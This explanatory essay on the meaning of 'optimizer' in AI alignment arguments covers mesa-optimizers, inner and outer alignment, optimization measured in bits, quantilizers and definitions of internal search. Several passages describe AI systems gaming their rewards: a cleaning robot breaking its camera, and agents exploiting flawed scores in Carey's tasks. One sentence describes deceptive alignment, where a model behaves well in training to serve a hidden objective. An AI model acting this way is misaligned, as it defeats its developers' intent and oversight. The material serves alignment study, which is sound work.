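# What "Optimizer" Means in Arguments about Learned Optimization

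## What is learned optimization, and why does the argument depend on one word?

Learned optimization is a possible outcome of machine learning in which a trained system, such as a neural network, carries out its own optimization process when it runs. Programmers choose the training process and the score that guides it, but not what the finished network does internally. If the network weighs options against some objective, nobody wrote that objective down. Some AI safety researchers worry that it could differ from the objective the programmers intended, and that a capable system would still pursue it effectively.

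Whether the worry applies to a given network depends on what counts as an "optimizer". People have used the word for systems that search through options, for systems that steer their surroundings toward some state, and for anything that behaves as though it had a target. A thermostat is an optimizer under only some of these definitions.

### Training as a search

A neural network is a long calculation that turns an input, such as a picture or text, into an output. What it computes depends on its parameters, which number in the billions in large models. A training algorithm sets the parameters automatically, adjusting them to improve the score given by an objective function. Programmers write this function, which is a rule that scores each option so that options can be compared. It is called a loss if lower scores are better and a reward if higher scores are better.

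The usual algorithm is gradient descent. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, a set of university lecture notes, compares it to finding low ground in the dark with a ball: put the ball down, let it roll a little, stop it, and repeat. Each position on the ground stands for one setting of the parameters, and the height of the ground is the loss $J$. At every step the algorithm changes each parameter $\theta_i$ by

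$$\Delta\theta_i = -\epsilon\,\frac{\partial J}{\partial\theta_i}$$

The derivative is the slope of the loss in that parameter's direction, and $\epsilon$, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. If the steps are small enough, the loss falls each time. The parameters settle where the loss is lower than at nearby points, though it may not be the lowest possible loss.

Language models go through more than one round of this. In pre-training, developers adjust the model to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text. Reinforcement learning usually comes later, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes it as rewarding desirable outputs and penalizing undesirable ones. In the simplest version that Hanada derives, the model generates responses and each response changes the parameters in proportion to its reward, so highly rewarded responses become more likely.

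In all these cases, the score depends only on what the network outputs on the training examples (leaving aside penalties that some developers place on the parameters). Two networks that give the same outputs on those examples earn the same score, however differently they work inside. Much of the argument about learned optimization starts from this fact.

### A network that optimizes

The standard vocabulary comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which calls a system an optimizer if it is "internally searching through a search space" of outputs, plans, policies or the like for elements that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". Gradient descent qualifies because it searches through possible parameter settings for ones with low loss. A planning program that goes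 through possible plans and picks one that scores well also qualifies.

A bottle cap does not qualify as an optimizer, although it keeps water in the bottle very reliably. A person searched for a shape that would do the job, but the cap itself runs no search. Filan, who gives this example in *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, wanted a definition that one could check by reading a program's code, without running it. Hubinger and colleagues don't count ordinary image classifiers as optimizers either, because although training has tuned them for accuracy, they generally do no optimizing of their own.

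A network could, however, learn to search. For example, a network that controls a robot might predict the results of several plans and carry out the plan whose predicted result scores best. The training process is then the *base optimizer*, and the score it uses to adjust the network is the *base objective*. The network is a *mesa-optimizer*, and the objective it uses to rank its plans is the *mesa-objective*. The prefix comes from Greek and is used as the opposite of "meta", because a mesa-optimizer is one level below the training process, whereas a meta-optimizer tunes that process from one level above.

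People often misread the term "mesa-optimizer" in two ways. It refers to the whole network, running a search algorithm, and not to a small agent that has formed inside it. The search must also come from training. The strongest chess and Go programs of 2019 combined learned heuristics with a tree search that programmers had written by hand, so they were optimizers by anyone's standard, but their search was not learned.

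According to Hanada, training might produce a network that searches because a model that must handle a wide variety of inputs may do better by working out a good answer each time than by storing one for every situation. This makes learned search plausible in principle, but it doesn't establish how often real training produces it.

The idea predates the term "mesa-optimizer". Arbital's *Optimization daemons*, an article on a website of explanatory essays, used "daemon" for an optimizer that appears when another system is under heavy optimization pressure. In this sense, humans are daemons of natural selection. The article probably dates from 2016, according to LessWrong Wiki's *Optimization daemons*. Hubinger and colleagues set out to replace the term because it had grown out of discussions of humans and evolution and carried anthropomorphic connotations. "Mesa-optimizer" is an uglier word,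 but it implies nothing about minds or motives.

### Two places where the objective can go wrong

Because there are two objectives, there are two gaps between what the programmers want and what the network does. *Outer alignment* is the problem of making the base objective match the programmers' intentions. Hanada repeats a well-known hypothetical about a cleaning robot that is rewarded whenever it detects no trash. The robot could earn that reward by breaking its own camera. The fault here is in the reward, so a better one would help.

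*Inner alignment* is the problem of making the mesa-objective match the base objective. It can fail even when the reward is exactly right, and Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with a maze. An agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. Every door in the training mazes happens to be red, and nothing else in them is. The test mazes have blue doors, along with some red objects that are not doors. An agent might have learned either of two objectives:

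| What the agent reaches | Score for "reach a door" | Score for "reach something red" |
|---|---|---|
| A red door (training) | 1 | 1 |
| A blue door (test) | 1 | 0 |
| A red object that is not a door (test) | 0 | 1 |

In the test mazes the agent might head reliably for the blue doors, in which case its objective was robustly aligned with the reward. It might head just as reliably for the red objects. The paper's name for this second condition is *pseudo-alignment*: the mesa-objective agrees with the base objective on the training data but not everywhere else. The agent might also simply get lost. That is a failure too, but a less worrying one, because a lost agent accomplishes little, while a pseudo-aligned agent still navigates mazes well and uses the skill to reach the wrong thing. (A more elaborate possibility is *deceptive alignment*, in which a model behaves as training rewards because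 it expects this to serve a different objective later.)

Both agents earn full reward in every training maze, so the rewards can't determine which one training produces. That depends on inductive biases, the built-in tendencies of the training algorithm and the network's design. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast that Filan hosts, Hubinger gave this as the main reason for defining optimizers by their internals. Inductive biases favor some internal mechanisms over others, such as simple ones over complicated ones, so predicting which network training will produce requires knowing how the candidates work inside.

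A real experiment resembles the red-door example. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a maze agent that had learned to reach a yellow diagonal line. When the experimenters gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it went for the gem 89 percent of the time. Training had not distinguished yellow objects from diagonal lines, and the agent had learned to follow color. The experiment doesn't show whether the agent searched for anything, because a network that merely turned toward yellow patches would have produced the same result. In the strict vocabulary, only a mesa-optimizer can be pseudo-aligned, so this case may not be pseudo-alignment. The paper's broader term, *goal misgeneralization*, covers any trained system that keeps its skill in a new setting but uses it toward the wrong outcome.

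### The analogy with evolution

The best-known illustration of learned optimization comes from biology. Natural selection favors organisms that pass on their genes, so one can treat it as a base optimizer with reproductive fitness as its base objective. Most of what it produced, such as plants, runs on fixed heuristics. But it also produced human brains, which plan and pursue objectives other than reproductive fitness, such as pleasure, love and the satisfaction of curiosity. In the environment where humans evolved, pursuing these objectives mostly led to more offspring. Today people use contraception, and a taste for sugar that helped their ancestors find scarce nutrition now makes many of them overweight.

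Hubinger and colleagues warn in a footnote that the real situation with evolution is more complicated and that they do not expect the analogy to survive intense scrutiny. They offer it as an illustration and, "to some extent, an existence proof". That seems about right, because the human case shows that an optimization process can produce optimizers with objectives that differ from its own, but not how often gradient descent does so.

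The paper itself also gives a reason for caution. Evolution selects DNA, which builds a brain indirectly, so much behavior has to pass through a compact genetic description. A general ability to search is one way to compress complicated behavior, and evolution may have favored it partly for that reason. Gradient descent sets a network's parameters directly and has no such bottleneck.

### One thermostat, several verdicts

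Four senses of "optimizer" run through this literature:

- *Internal search*: the system generates or compares options inside itself and chooses among them by an objective represented there, as in the 2019 definition.
- *Selection*: the process can try many candidates, score each one and keep the best, whether it does this in a computer's memory or, like natural selection, with living organisms.
- *Control*: the system gets one path through the world and must steer along it using whatever feedback it receives, as a heat-seeking missile does.
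- *Behavior*: the system acts as though it pursued some outcome, whatever happens inside.

Demski (2019) drew the contrast between selection and control in *Selection vs Control*, a reply to the 2019 mesa-optimization paper. Demski complained that people had been using one word for two rather different things, and that that paper's definition covered selection but ruled out control, a choice Demski did not find obviously right.

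A thermostat has a sensor, a switch and a setting, and it turns the heating on when the room is colder than the setting. It never lists possible actions or compares their likely results, so it is not an optimizer in the sense of internal search or of selection. It is a controller, though, and about the simplest there is, because it reads the temperature and corrects it. It also passes the behavioral test, since someone who saw only a winter's temperature readings could summarize them by saying that something was holding the room at 20 degrees. An ordinary thermostat even represents its target explicitly, in the setting on the dial, which shows that a system can have an internal target without searching for ways to reach it.

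A typical chess program is an optimizer under every definition. It examines many possible moves and scores them, which is selection, and it does this internally, using an objective represented in the program. During the game it plays a single sequence of moves and cannot take any of them back, which is control, and anyone watching would say that it plays to win. If all trained networks resembled either chess programs or bottle caps, nobody would need to argue about the word. Plants are harder to classify. Hubinger and colleagues group them with things that merely carry out heuristics, while Demski considers a plant more like a very complex thermostat, which achieves complicated goals in complicated environments without any apparent target written down inside it. A large neural network could be like the chess program or like the plant, and its outputs on the training data may not show which.

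This matters because the argument for worrying about inner alignment uses "optimizer" in two steps. The first is that training can produce an optimizer whose objective differs from the base objective. The second is that such an optimizer will keep pursuing its own objective competently in a new situation. Suppose someone accepts the first step because a network behaves as though it had a target, and the second because a system that searches can find new ways to reach its goal when circumstances change. "Optimizer" then means something different in each step, so the conclusion does not follow.

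Hubinger and colleagues avoid the shift by always using "optimizer" to mean a system that searches internally. Their definition therefore excludes a system that steers powerfully without searching, however much damage it might do. They also grant that "optimizer" has no general and precise definition, which makes it hard to tell whether a given network is one. They concede in a footnote that their real concern is optimization toward a coherent but unsafe objective, and that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for that.

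## Does an optimizer find the best option, or only a better one?

The 2019 definition requires a search for options that score high, but it doesn't specify how high. A program that always returns the best possible option meets it, and so does a program that looks at two options and keeps the better one. Ordinary speech is just as loose, since someone who has "optimized" a delivery route may have found the shortest possible route or may only have cut ten minutes off the old one. The difference matters because some worries about learned optimization concern systems that raise the score on an objective as far as possible.

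### Checking everything and climbing from where you are

Suppose a machine has eight settings in a row, with scores of 2, 5, 9, 6, 3, 7, 14 and 8. *Exhaustive search* tries all eight and returns the seventh, which scores 14. Mathematicians call this setting the argmax, the input that gives a function its highest value. Exhaustive search always finds the best option, but it is practical only for small problems. A device with 100 on/off switches has about $10^{30}$ settings, and a computer that checked a billion of them every second would need about 40 trillion years.

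*Hill climbing* takes far less computation. It starts at one setting, moves to the better neighbor, and stops when neither neighbor is an improvement. From the first setting, it goes from 2 to 5 to 9 and stops because the next score is 6. The 9 is a *local* peak, higher than its neighbors but lower than the *global* peak of 14. From the fifth setting, the same procedure climbs to 7 and then to 14. The result therefore depends on the starting point, and the procedure cannot detect whether a higher peak exists elsewhere.

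Gradient descent, the usual base optimizer in machine learning, is a kind of hill climbing that minimizes a value instead of maximizing it. It can get stuck in the same way, at a point that is better than those nearby but not the best overall. So it improves a network but isn't guaranteed to find the best one.

A method can also find the best option without improving on an earlier one. If the score is $f(x) = 10 - (x-3)^2$, setting the slope, $-2(x-3)$, to zero gives $x = 3$ without first trying a worse value of $x$. A commenter raised a case like this against an essay by Alex Flint, which defines optimization as a physical system's tendency to move toward target states, a process that happens over time. Another commenter suggested using "maximizer" for whatever finds the highest value and "optimizer" for whatever takes a starting state and reaches a higher-scoring one.

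The proposal's use of "maximizer" is worth adopting because the word is hard to misread. Its use of "optimizer" for the weaker idea is more awkward. Solving for $x = 3$ would no longer count as optimization, which would surprise most mathematicians, and "optimizer" already has several other meanings. "Improving process" is a plainer name for the weaker idea.

### Measuring optimization in bits

Optimization can also be a matter of degree. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed a measure based on how rare a result is. It needs a ranking of the possible outcomes and a baseline, which gives the probability of each outcome if no optimization were going on. The power of a process is then

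$$-\log_2 P(\text{an outcome at least as good as the one reached})$$

where $P$ comes from the baseline. If all outcomes are equally likely, $P$ is just the fraction of outcomes that are at least as good. With 1,024 equally likely outcomes, the measure works out as follows:

| Rank of the outcome reached | Fraction at least as good | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 1/1,024 | 10 |
| 4 | 4/1,024 | 8 |
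| 8 | 8/1,024 | 7 |
| 512 | 512/1,024 | 1 |
| 900 | 900/1,024 | 0.2 |

Each additional bit halves the size of the target. Matching a 10-bit result by drawing outcomes at random from the baseline would take about 1,000 tries on average, and matching a 20-bit result would take about a million. Many real achievements are far rarer than that. In Yudkowsky's example, shuffling the letters of a book until they form a play as good as Shakespeare's would take far more than a trillion attempts.

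This measure doesn't track improvement, because its formula doesn't include the starting point. A process that climbs from rank 900 to rank 512 has made things better but scores only 1 bit, since half of all blind draws would do at least as well. One that slips from rank 4 to rank 8 scores 7 bits even though it has made things worse, because few outcomes are as good as the one where it ended.

### Problems with the measure

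A different baseline can reverse these verdicts. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a 2023 review of such proposals, describes the baseline as our beliefs about what would happen if we did not act, or if we took some default action. Suppose everything would have stayed exactly as it was without the two processes. The climb to rank 512 then had a baseline probability of zero, so it counts as infinitely many bits, while the slip to rank 8 counts as none. For a real system, the baseline is a guess about a world without that system. A full description of an outcome includes the system itself, so someone has to decide which differences to ignore before comparing the two worlds. This is easy for a thermostat but much harder for a system that would change most of its surroundings.

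The score also depends on which outcomes count as possible. A program whose goal is to print the smallest whole number, counting from zero, prints 0. If the display has room for three digits, there are 1,000 possible outputs and the program scores about 10 bits. With a six-digit display it scores about 20 bits, although the task is no harder.

The measure also doesn't account for effort. In the discussion below Yudkowsky's essay, a commenter compared a system that climbs a single hill with one that finds the highest of many peaks. The second seems more powerful, but if the two spaces are the same size and the systems reach equally rare points, they get the same number of bits. Yudkowsky answered that the measure only counts outcomes, and that how hard a problem is depends on who is searching. By this measure, exhaustive search, the crudest method, scores as high as anything can, and a mediocre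 planner with an army may outscore a brilliant one in a prison cell. These results seem acceptable if the question is how much a system can do, but they make bits a poor measure of intelligence.

Ranks also don't measure how much better one outcome is than another, which matters when choosing between gambles. For example, suppose the choice is between a coin flip that gives either the best outcome or the 512th, and the certainty of the second best. If the best outcome is worth a million times as much as any other, the coin flip is better. If it is worth barely more than the second best, the certain outcome may be much better. The ranks are the same in both cases, so no rule that uses only ranks can get both right. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) makes the broader complaint that definitions of optimization based only on rankings are quite limiting.

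Yudkowsky concedes that nobody can calculate exact figures for most real problems and offers the measure as an ideal standard. It is most useful for comparing results within one problem, with the ranking and baseline held fixed. A neural network has no single number of bits in general.

### Which worries depend on strength

Objectives that people write down usually leave something out. Taylor's *Another view of quantilizers* (2016) gives the example of a paperclip factory. Factories that make more paperclips tend to be more useful to their owners, but one that made an extremely high number would probably be quite bad for its owner. This is a form of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop tracking what people care about once they use it as a target. In *Edge instantiation*, Yudkowsky hypothesizes that for most objectives people might try to specify for an advanced AI, the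 highest-scoring solution will lie at an extreme that looks weird to them.

Small examples are easy to produce. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, trained agents on three simulated tasks where the score only roughly matched the intended goal. A car, scored on how far right it was, stayed on the right-hand hill and never went to the finish line. A hopping robot, scored on how far it leaned forward, leaned until it fell over. A pinball player trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it could bounce forever.

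None of these agents was strictly a maximizer, because their learning algorithms improved them step by step and could have stopped at a local peak. They still got far enough up the scale to depart from the intended behavior. So extreme actions require getting close to the top of the ranking, but not finding the very best option. A process that only makes improvements can get that close if it runs for long enough on a favorable problem. A few steps of improvement from an ordinary starting point give much less reason to expect extreme actions.

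Pursuing the wrong thing requires much less strength. The maze agent that went for a yellow gem instead of a red diagonal line was choosing between two objects, and getting the preferred one of two equally likely options takes only one bit of optimization. Finding a way through the maze took more skill, but the error was in which object the agent headed for. A weak optimizer can therefore have a misaligned objective, but the argument that it will pursue that objective to a bizarre extreme needs a further premise about its strength.

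### Quantilizers: stopping short of the maximum

Asking a system for a plan that is good enough, such as one with at least a 95 percent chance of success, does not rule out extreme plans. A bizarre plan with a 99.9999 percent chance of success also meets that threshold, and so might a plan to build a maximizer and hand it the job.

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a different compromise called a *quantilizer*, described in MIRI's *New paper* (2015). It starts from a base distribution over actions, such as how likely a human would be to take each one. It ranks the actions by expected utility, the average score weighted by probability, and picks at random from the top fraction $q$. A 0.1-quantilizer picks from the top 10 percent. With $q = 1$ it imitates the base distribution, and as $q$ shrinks toward zero it approaches a maximizer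 over the actions possible under the base distribution. Humans rarely build maximizers, so a quantilizer based on human behavior would be unlikely to build one.

The safety guarantee follows from a short calculation. Let $D(a)$ be the base probability of action $a$. The quantilizer throws away the lower-ranked actions and scales up the rest by $1/q$, so its own probability of choosing $a$, written $Q(a)$, is never more than $D(a)/q$. If each action has some cost $c(a)$ that is never negative, then

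$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,c(a)$$

The expected cost is at most $1/q$ times what it would be under the base distribution. This holds even if nobody knows what the costs are.

Suppose a human trader is equally likely to use any of 1,000 plans. All are harmless except one, which makes the most money but crashes the market and does $1 billion of damage. Choosing a plan as the trader would has an expected cost of $1 million. A 0.1-quantilizer chooses at random among the top 100 plans, so its expected cost is $10 million, and a 0.01-quantilizer's is $100 million. A maximizer crashes the market every time. A $q$-quantilizer gets at least $\log_2(1/q)$ bits of optimization, measured over plans, so each extra guaranteed bit doubles the bound on expected cost.

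MIRI reports Taylor's result that no other strategy does better under this kind of cost limit, because a strategy that puts more weight on some action is more likely to incur the hidden cost if that action carries it.

The bound is weak when disasters are not rare enough in the base distribution to offset the factor of $1/q$. In the trading example, a 0.001-quantilizer can choose only the plan that crashes the market. Repeated choices make this worse. Choosing from the top 10 percent twice in a row can make a particular pair of actions 100 times as likely as under the base distribution, and six such choices can make a particular sequence a million times as likely. According to MIRI's summary, ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games and depend strongly on the base distribution. That distribution is hard to specify. For example, a very accurate model of one person might predict a single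 action with near certainty, leaving the quantilizer almost nothing to choose from.

The guarantee also assumes that whatever the written objective omits can only make things worse, or at least can't make them better without limit. Carey shows that if the omitted part can be arbitrarily good or arbitrarily bad, only pure imitation has a guarantee. Terrible and wonderful actions might balance out in the base distribution, and a quantilizer could keep the terrible ones and discard the rest. If the omitted losses have a limit and the omitted gains don't, either imitation or full optimization offers a better guarantee than anything in between.

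In Carey's three tasks, quantilizers earned more true reward than the agents trained to maximize the flawed score. A 0.01-quantilizer also clearly beat imitation on the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the car and pinball tasks, even though pinball was the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied. The quantilizers learned from a limited set of recorded games, so they only approximated the ideal quantilizer.

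*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) supports the idea in a different setting, where an agent's reward signal is wrong in some states. If 100 states show a reward of at least 0.9 but five of them have a true reward of 0, picking one at random gives an average true reward of at least 0.855. A maximizer picks the state with the highest observed reward, which may be one of the five. But the bound can be much weaker if the agent can't stay in one good state and has to spend much of its time traveling between good states.

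It is still unclear whether any important job suits a quantilizer. According to Carey's companion essay, *When to use quantilization*, performing somewhat better than a human would have to be enough for such a job, and everything that matters would have to appear in either the written objective or the human demonstrations.

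## When does a system count as searching internally?

The 2019 definition has four parts: a space of options, a search through that space, an objective that scores the options, and an explicit representation of the objective inside the system. A route planner meets all four conditions. It searches through possible routes for one with a short travel time, and its code contains lines that add up the minutes.

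The parts of a neural network are not labeled this way. Hubinger and colleagues give TreeQN, a reinforcement-learning agent, as an example of what a network that optimizes might look like. TreeQN estimates how much reward each available action will lead to by building and searching a tree of predicted future states, which it represents in an internal code. Because its designers built in this procedure, TreeQN is an optimizer but not a mesa-optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a sufficiently flexible network could learn something similar by itself.

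### Why the definition looks inside

In the AXRP interview, Filan challenged the focus on internals. Filan argued that gradient descent mostly selects for behavior and that researchers could say little about how networks work inside, so it might be easier to predict that training will produce networks that *behave* as if they were optimizing the training score. Hubinger agreed that training rewards behavior, but replied that networks that behave identically in training can act very differently afterwards, depending on their internals.

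Hubinger also argued that when a system picks one option out of a huge number, the criterion it uses has a large effect on the output, so people should want that criterion to be one they like. This reason has nothing to do with predicting the results of training.

This reasoning matters most if the criterion is stable enough to push the system's behavior in one direction. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search provides enough structure for coherent objectives, though they acknowledge in a footnote that it may be neither necessary nor sufficient.

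OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2 at a roughly professional level, suggests that a system may not need search to pursue a goal. Its agents clearly played to win, yet Hubinger guessed that they relied on a lot of heuristics and did little searching. A system could also search without having an overall goal, by running many small searches with a different criterion each time. So finding that a network searches would not by itself show that it pursues anything in particular.

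### Equations and single steps

It is hard to say which calculations are searches. Dividing both sides of $2x = 3$ by 2 gives $x = 1.5$ without generating or scoring any candidates. Elimination, the school method for solving several equations at once, doesn't use candidates or scores either. It adds or subtracts the equations until only one unknown is left, then reads off its value.

The same equation can also be turned into an optimization problem, as in University of Ottawa's *Great Algorithms Lecture 2* (2025), by choosing a loss that is lowest at the correct answer. One such loss is $(2x-3)^2$, which has slope $4(2x-3)$. Gradient descent from $x = 0$ with a learning rate of 0.1 gives 1.2, then 1.44, then 1.488, and so on toward 1.5. This looks much more like a search, because the method repeatedly improves a guess.

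But with a learning rate of 1/8, a single step gives

$$x - \tfrac{1}{8}\cdot 4(2x-3) = x - x + 1.5 = 1.5$$

Because the starting guess cancels out, one step of gradient descent reaches the answer from any starting point. That step is then the same calculation as dividing 3 by 2, so whether it counts as a search depends on how one describes it.

*Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar case in real networks. It shows that one simplified layer of a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, can do exactly what one gradient step does when fitting a formula to data. A network that took one such step and then acted on the result would be a poor example of an optimizer, because the layer has the step for one particular loss built in and contains nothing that could work out the step for a different loss.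 If that were enough to make the network an optimizer, any program would be one, since one can always invent a function that is highest when the program does what it does.

Sources disagree about whether gradient descent with many steps counts as search. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, an essay from 2022, treats search as a matter of degree. A search evaluates candidates and returns the best, and the more candidates it considers, the more search-like it is. The essay names gradient descent as a central example. In the discussion below *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, the web version of a chapter of the 2019 paper, a commenter doubted that following a gradient is search at all. Gradient descent never generates a set of alternatives to compare. But it is plainly meant to count under the 2019 paper's definition, so "search" there has to include repeatedly improving one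 candidate.

Conversely, some solvers obviously search but may not optimize. A SAT solver looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of logical conditions. Skalse, one of the 2019 paper's authors, pointed out in the discussion of *Two senses of "optimizer"* that many such solvers work by satisfying as many conditions as possible, which is optimization. Another commenter suggested that a solver that tries random values until all the conditions are satisfied might not be an optimizer. One could reply that this solver has an objective with only two scores, pass and fail, which the 2019 definition doesn't rule out.

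### An attempt at a tight definition

*Searching for Searching for Search*, an essay published in 2024, tries to pin the concept down for researchers who want to find search algorithms inside trained networks. They hope that finding the search would reveal the network's goal, and perhaps let them swap in another one. The essay starts by comparing three methods:

| Method | Options at the start | What it does at each step |
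|---|---|---|
| Babble and prune | Several, generated at random | Scores them and uses the best to guide the next batch |
| Stochastic gradient descent | One | Modifies it by a fixed procedure |
| Binary search | All of them | Discards half |

These have little in common. The options don't have to be actions, because a system could search for a good outcome and work backward, or look for points in between, such as the chokepoints of a maze. The essay lists ten kinds of step a search might include, such as generating options, eliminating them, merging several into one, and regrouping them. These kinds overlap, since merging two options is equivalent to modifying one and eliminating the other.

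The resulting definition covers any process that forms initial sets of options, repeatedly uses them to produce new sets, and ends by choosing a single action. The author believes it captures everything one could reasonably call search, but adds that "the only problem with it is that it's useless." The definition is too broad to help a researcher decide what to look for in a network.

Solving equations by elimination shows how broad the definition is. Take the equations $x + y = 5$ and $x - y = 1$. At the start, every pair of numbers is an option. The first equation narrows the options to a line, and the second narrows them to one point, $x = 3$ and $y = 2$. Described this way, elimination resembles binary search and seems to fit the definition. According to the essay, a thermostat also comes close if one thinks of it as searching over "up" and "down".

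A narrower definition, such as one that requires a specific algorithm, could miss networks that approximate search in a way people wouldn't recognize. The author suggests looking instead for individual steps of search, such as evaluating options, which are easier to define.

A system can search by comparing options without scoring them, and its comparisons may be inconsistent. If it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, its choice depends on the order in which it compares them. If it compares A with B first and then the winner with C, it ends up with C. If it starts with B and C and then compares the winner with A, it ends up with A. This is a search by most standards, but no objective function describes it, because no set of scores could rank A above B, B above C, and C above A. The author thinks that many possible search algorithms suggest no overall goal, so finding one in a system might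 tell researchers less than they hope.

### What makes an objective explicit?

The definition also requires that the system represent its objective explicitly. Filan tested this requirement in the AXRP interview with an imaginary program for getting through a maze. The program has a variable called `my_utility`, which measures the length of a path, and a function called `my_maximizer`, which the programmer has mistakenly written to find the *lowest* value. Someone who read only the names would conclude that the program looks for the longest path, when it finds the shortest one.

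Hubinger answered that the true objective is the negative of the one in the variable. That seems right, but it means that the objective depends on how the rest of the system uses the variable, so finding and reading the variable isn't enough to identify it. Filan then raised a harder version of the problem. Real optimizers are imperfect, so the function inside them and what they actually achieve will usually differ somewhat, and it isn't obvious which to call the objective. Hubinger responded by limiting the term "mesa-optimizer" to models that have a fairly coherent search process and objective, and said that many models, including some worrying ones, may have neither.

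So an objective doesn't have to be readable from the weights at a glance. A more useful test is whether changing part of the network would make it search for a different result just as skillfully. The route planner passes, because replacing minutes with miles makes it find the shortest route instead of the fastest. A layer with one gradient step built in fails. This test has no sharp boundary either, because if an experimenter has to rewrite half the network to change its target, it is hard to say whether they have redirected the old search or built a new one.

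Redirection raises a puzzle about gradient descent, which came up in an online argument over whether GPT-4 is a mesa-optimizer. One side held that it isn't, because it optimizes different things depending on the prompt and has no fixed objective of its own. The other side replied that by this standard gradient descent isn't an optimizer either, since it optimizes whatever function a programmer gives it and does nothing without one.

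"Gradient descent" can mean two things. The general method takes a starting set of parameters $\theta$ and a loss $L$, and can be written as $GD(\theta, L)$. In any actual training run, the programmers have already chosen the loss, which leaves $GD_L(\theta)$, a function of the parameters alone. Under the 2019 definition, only the version with a fixed loss is an optimizer, because the general method has no objective.

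This works well for training, where the loss normally stays the same throughout. It is less decisive for GPT-4, because a prompt could supply an objective much as a programmer does, and the definition doesn't specify how long a system must keep an objective to count. Humans don't optimize all the time either. Still, the rest of the 2019 paper refers to *the* mesa-objective of a network, which makes most sense if one objective persists across inputs.

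### Containing an optimizer and being one

A network might also use search as a tool. In the comments on *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, a reader described a network that uses the same optimization machinery to predict other agents' actions and to plan its own. The reader argued that such a network *contains* an optimizer but is not one itself, because something else decides how to use the machinery. The reply was that training would have produced all of it, and that the system could use its machinery however it liked. The reader accepted this but thought the distinction still mattered.

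A network can search internally without using the search's criterion to select its outputs. For example, a network that predicts beginners' chess moves might first search for the best move and then estimate how likely a beginner is to miss it. It would contain a search for winning moves, but it would often output a blunder. Hubinger and colleagues define the mesa-objective as the criterion a mesa-optimizer uses to select among possible *outputs*, so winning is not this network's mesa-objective, even though a researcher who found the search might easily think it was.

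Humans are a harder case. Filan asked whether someone who plans their year, decides to play Go and then searches for good moves is an optimizer inside an optimizer. Hubinger thought not, because the person is probably using the same machinery for both tasks and is one optimizer "optimizing for different things at different points". That is a sensible way to count optimizers, but it makes the person's objective harder to identify. Hubinger called humans a relatively non-central example of mesa-optimizers and did not claim to know their mesa-objective.

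Another commenter on *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* expected trained networks to be similarly untidy. Someone may want a family and later decide to devote their life to public service, and it isn't clear that a single objective explains both choices. A network could likewise have broad abilities without splitting neatly into an objective and the skills that serve it. The commenter thought such a network could be more dangerous than a tidy one.

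### Optimizing now or in advance

Beren Millidge proposed a different distinction in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* (2022). A *direct* optimizer works out its answer to each problem by optimizing when the problem arrives. An *amortised* optimizer applies a mapping from problems to answers that it has learned from solutions found earlier. It is called amortised because the computation used in training is spread over many later uses.

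A reader of Millidge's essay suggested an example in which a language model gives a good response to one prompt in ten, and a reward model, a second network, can recognize the good ones. The direct method is to generate 20 responses to each prompt and keep the one with the highest score. The chance that at least one is good is $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or about 88 percent. The amortised method is to collect many of these top-scoring responses and train the model to produce responses like them. Afterwards it needs to generate only one response per prompt. If the collecting and training take as much compute as generating a million responses, the amortised method uses less compute overall after about 53,000 prompts, since it generates 19 fewer responses for each one.

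The two methods may give similar answers to familiar prompts, but if the developers replace the reward model, the direct method follows the new scores immediately, whereas the amortised model behaves as before until someone retrains it. With more computing power, a direct chess program can search deeper and find moves unlike any it has played before. An amortised player depends on how well its training generalizes, so Millidge expects its behavior to stay closer to what it has done in the past.

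Many systems combine direct and amortised optimisation. In a Go program such as AlphaGo, the learned heuristics are the amortised part, and they greatly reduce the computation needed for the hand-written tree search. Millidge thinks humans also combine the two, using habits for familiar tasks and deliberate planning for difficult new ones.

Some readers objected that this was the 2019 distinction under another name. A direct optimizer chooses its output by optimizing an objective at run time, which sounds almost exactly like a mesa-optimizer. The objection is largely correct, but a mesa-optimizer's search must come from training, while programmers may have written a direct optimizer's search themselves. Millidge says in a postscript that the worry about mesa-optimizers is that amortised training might produce a direct optimizer somewhere inside the network.

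The 2019 paper mostly calls the alternative to search "heuristics", which could mean any collection of rules of thumb. Millidge's term "amortised" adds the idea that these heuristics may hold the results of a great deal of earlier optimization, so a network that never searches can still be very capable. One commenter argued that such a network isn't safer merely because it models a distribution of solutions, since one can describe almost any task that way.

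### Partial search

Both distinctions are easiest to apply to clean cases, and real networks may not be clean cases. *Clarifying mesa-optimization*, an essay from a training program for alignment researchers, compares a network to a chess grandmaster who has one second to choose a move. A second is too short to search carefully through possible continuations, so the grandmaster relies on intuition. Years of play, including many hours of working through moves explicitly, have shaped that intuition so that it approximates a search without being one.

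According to the essay, current networks probably work in a similar way, using a messy stack of heuristics with some elements of search, mainly because of their architecture. A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers and cannot keep repeating one layer until it finds a good answer. To repeat one simple operation many times, as tree search does, it would need a separate copy of that operation in each of many layers, which seems a wasteful use of its capacity. (A language model can get around this limit by writing out intermediate steps and reading them back.) A commenter replied that the copies might be worth the space if a general search procedure helped with many tasks.

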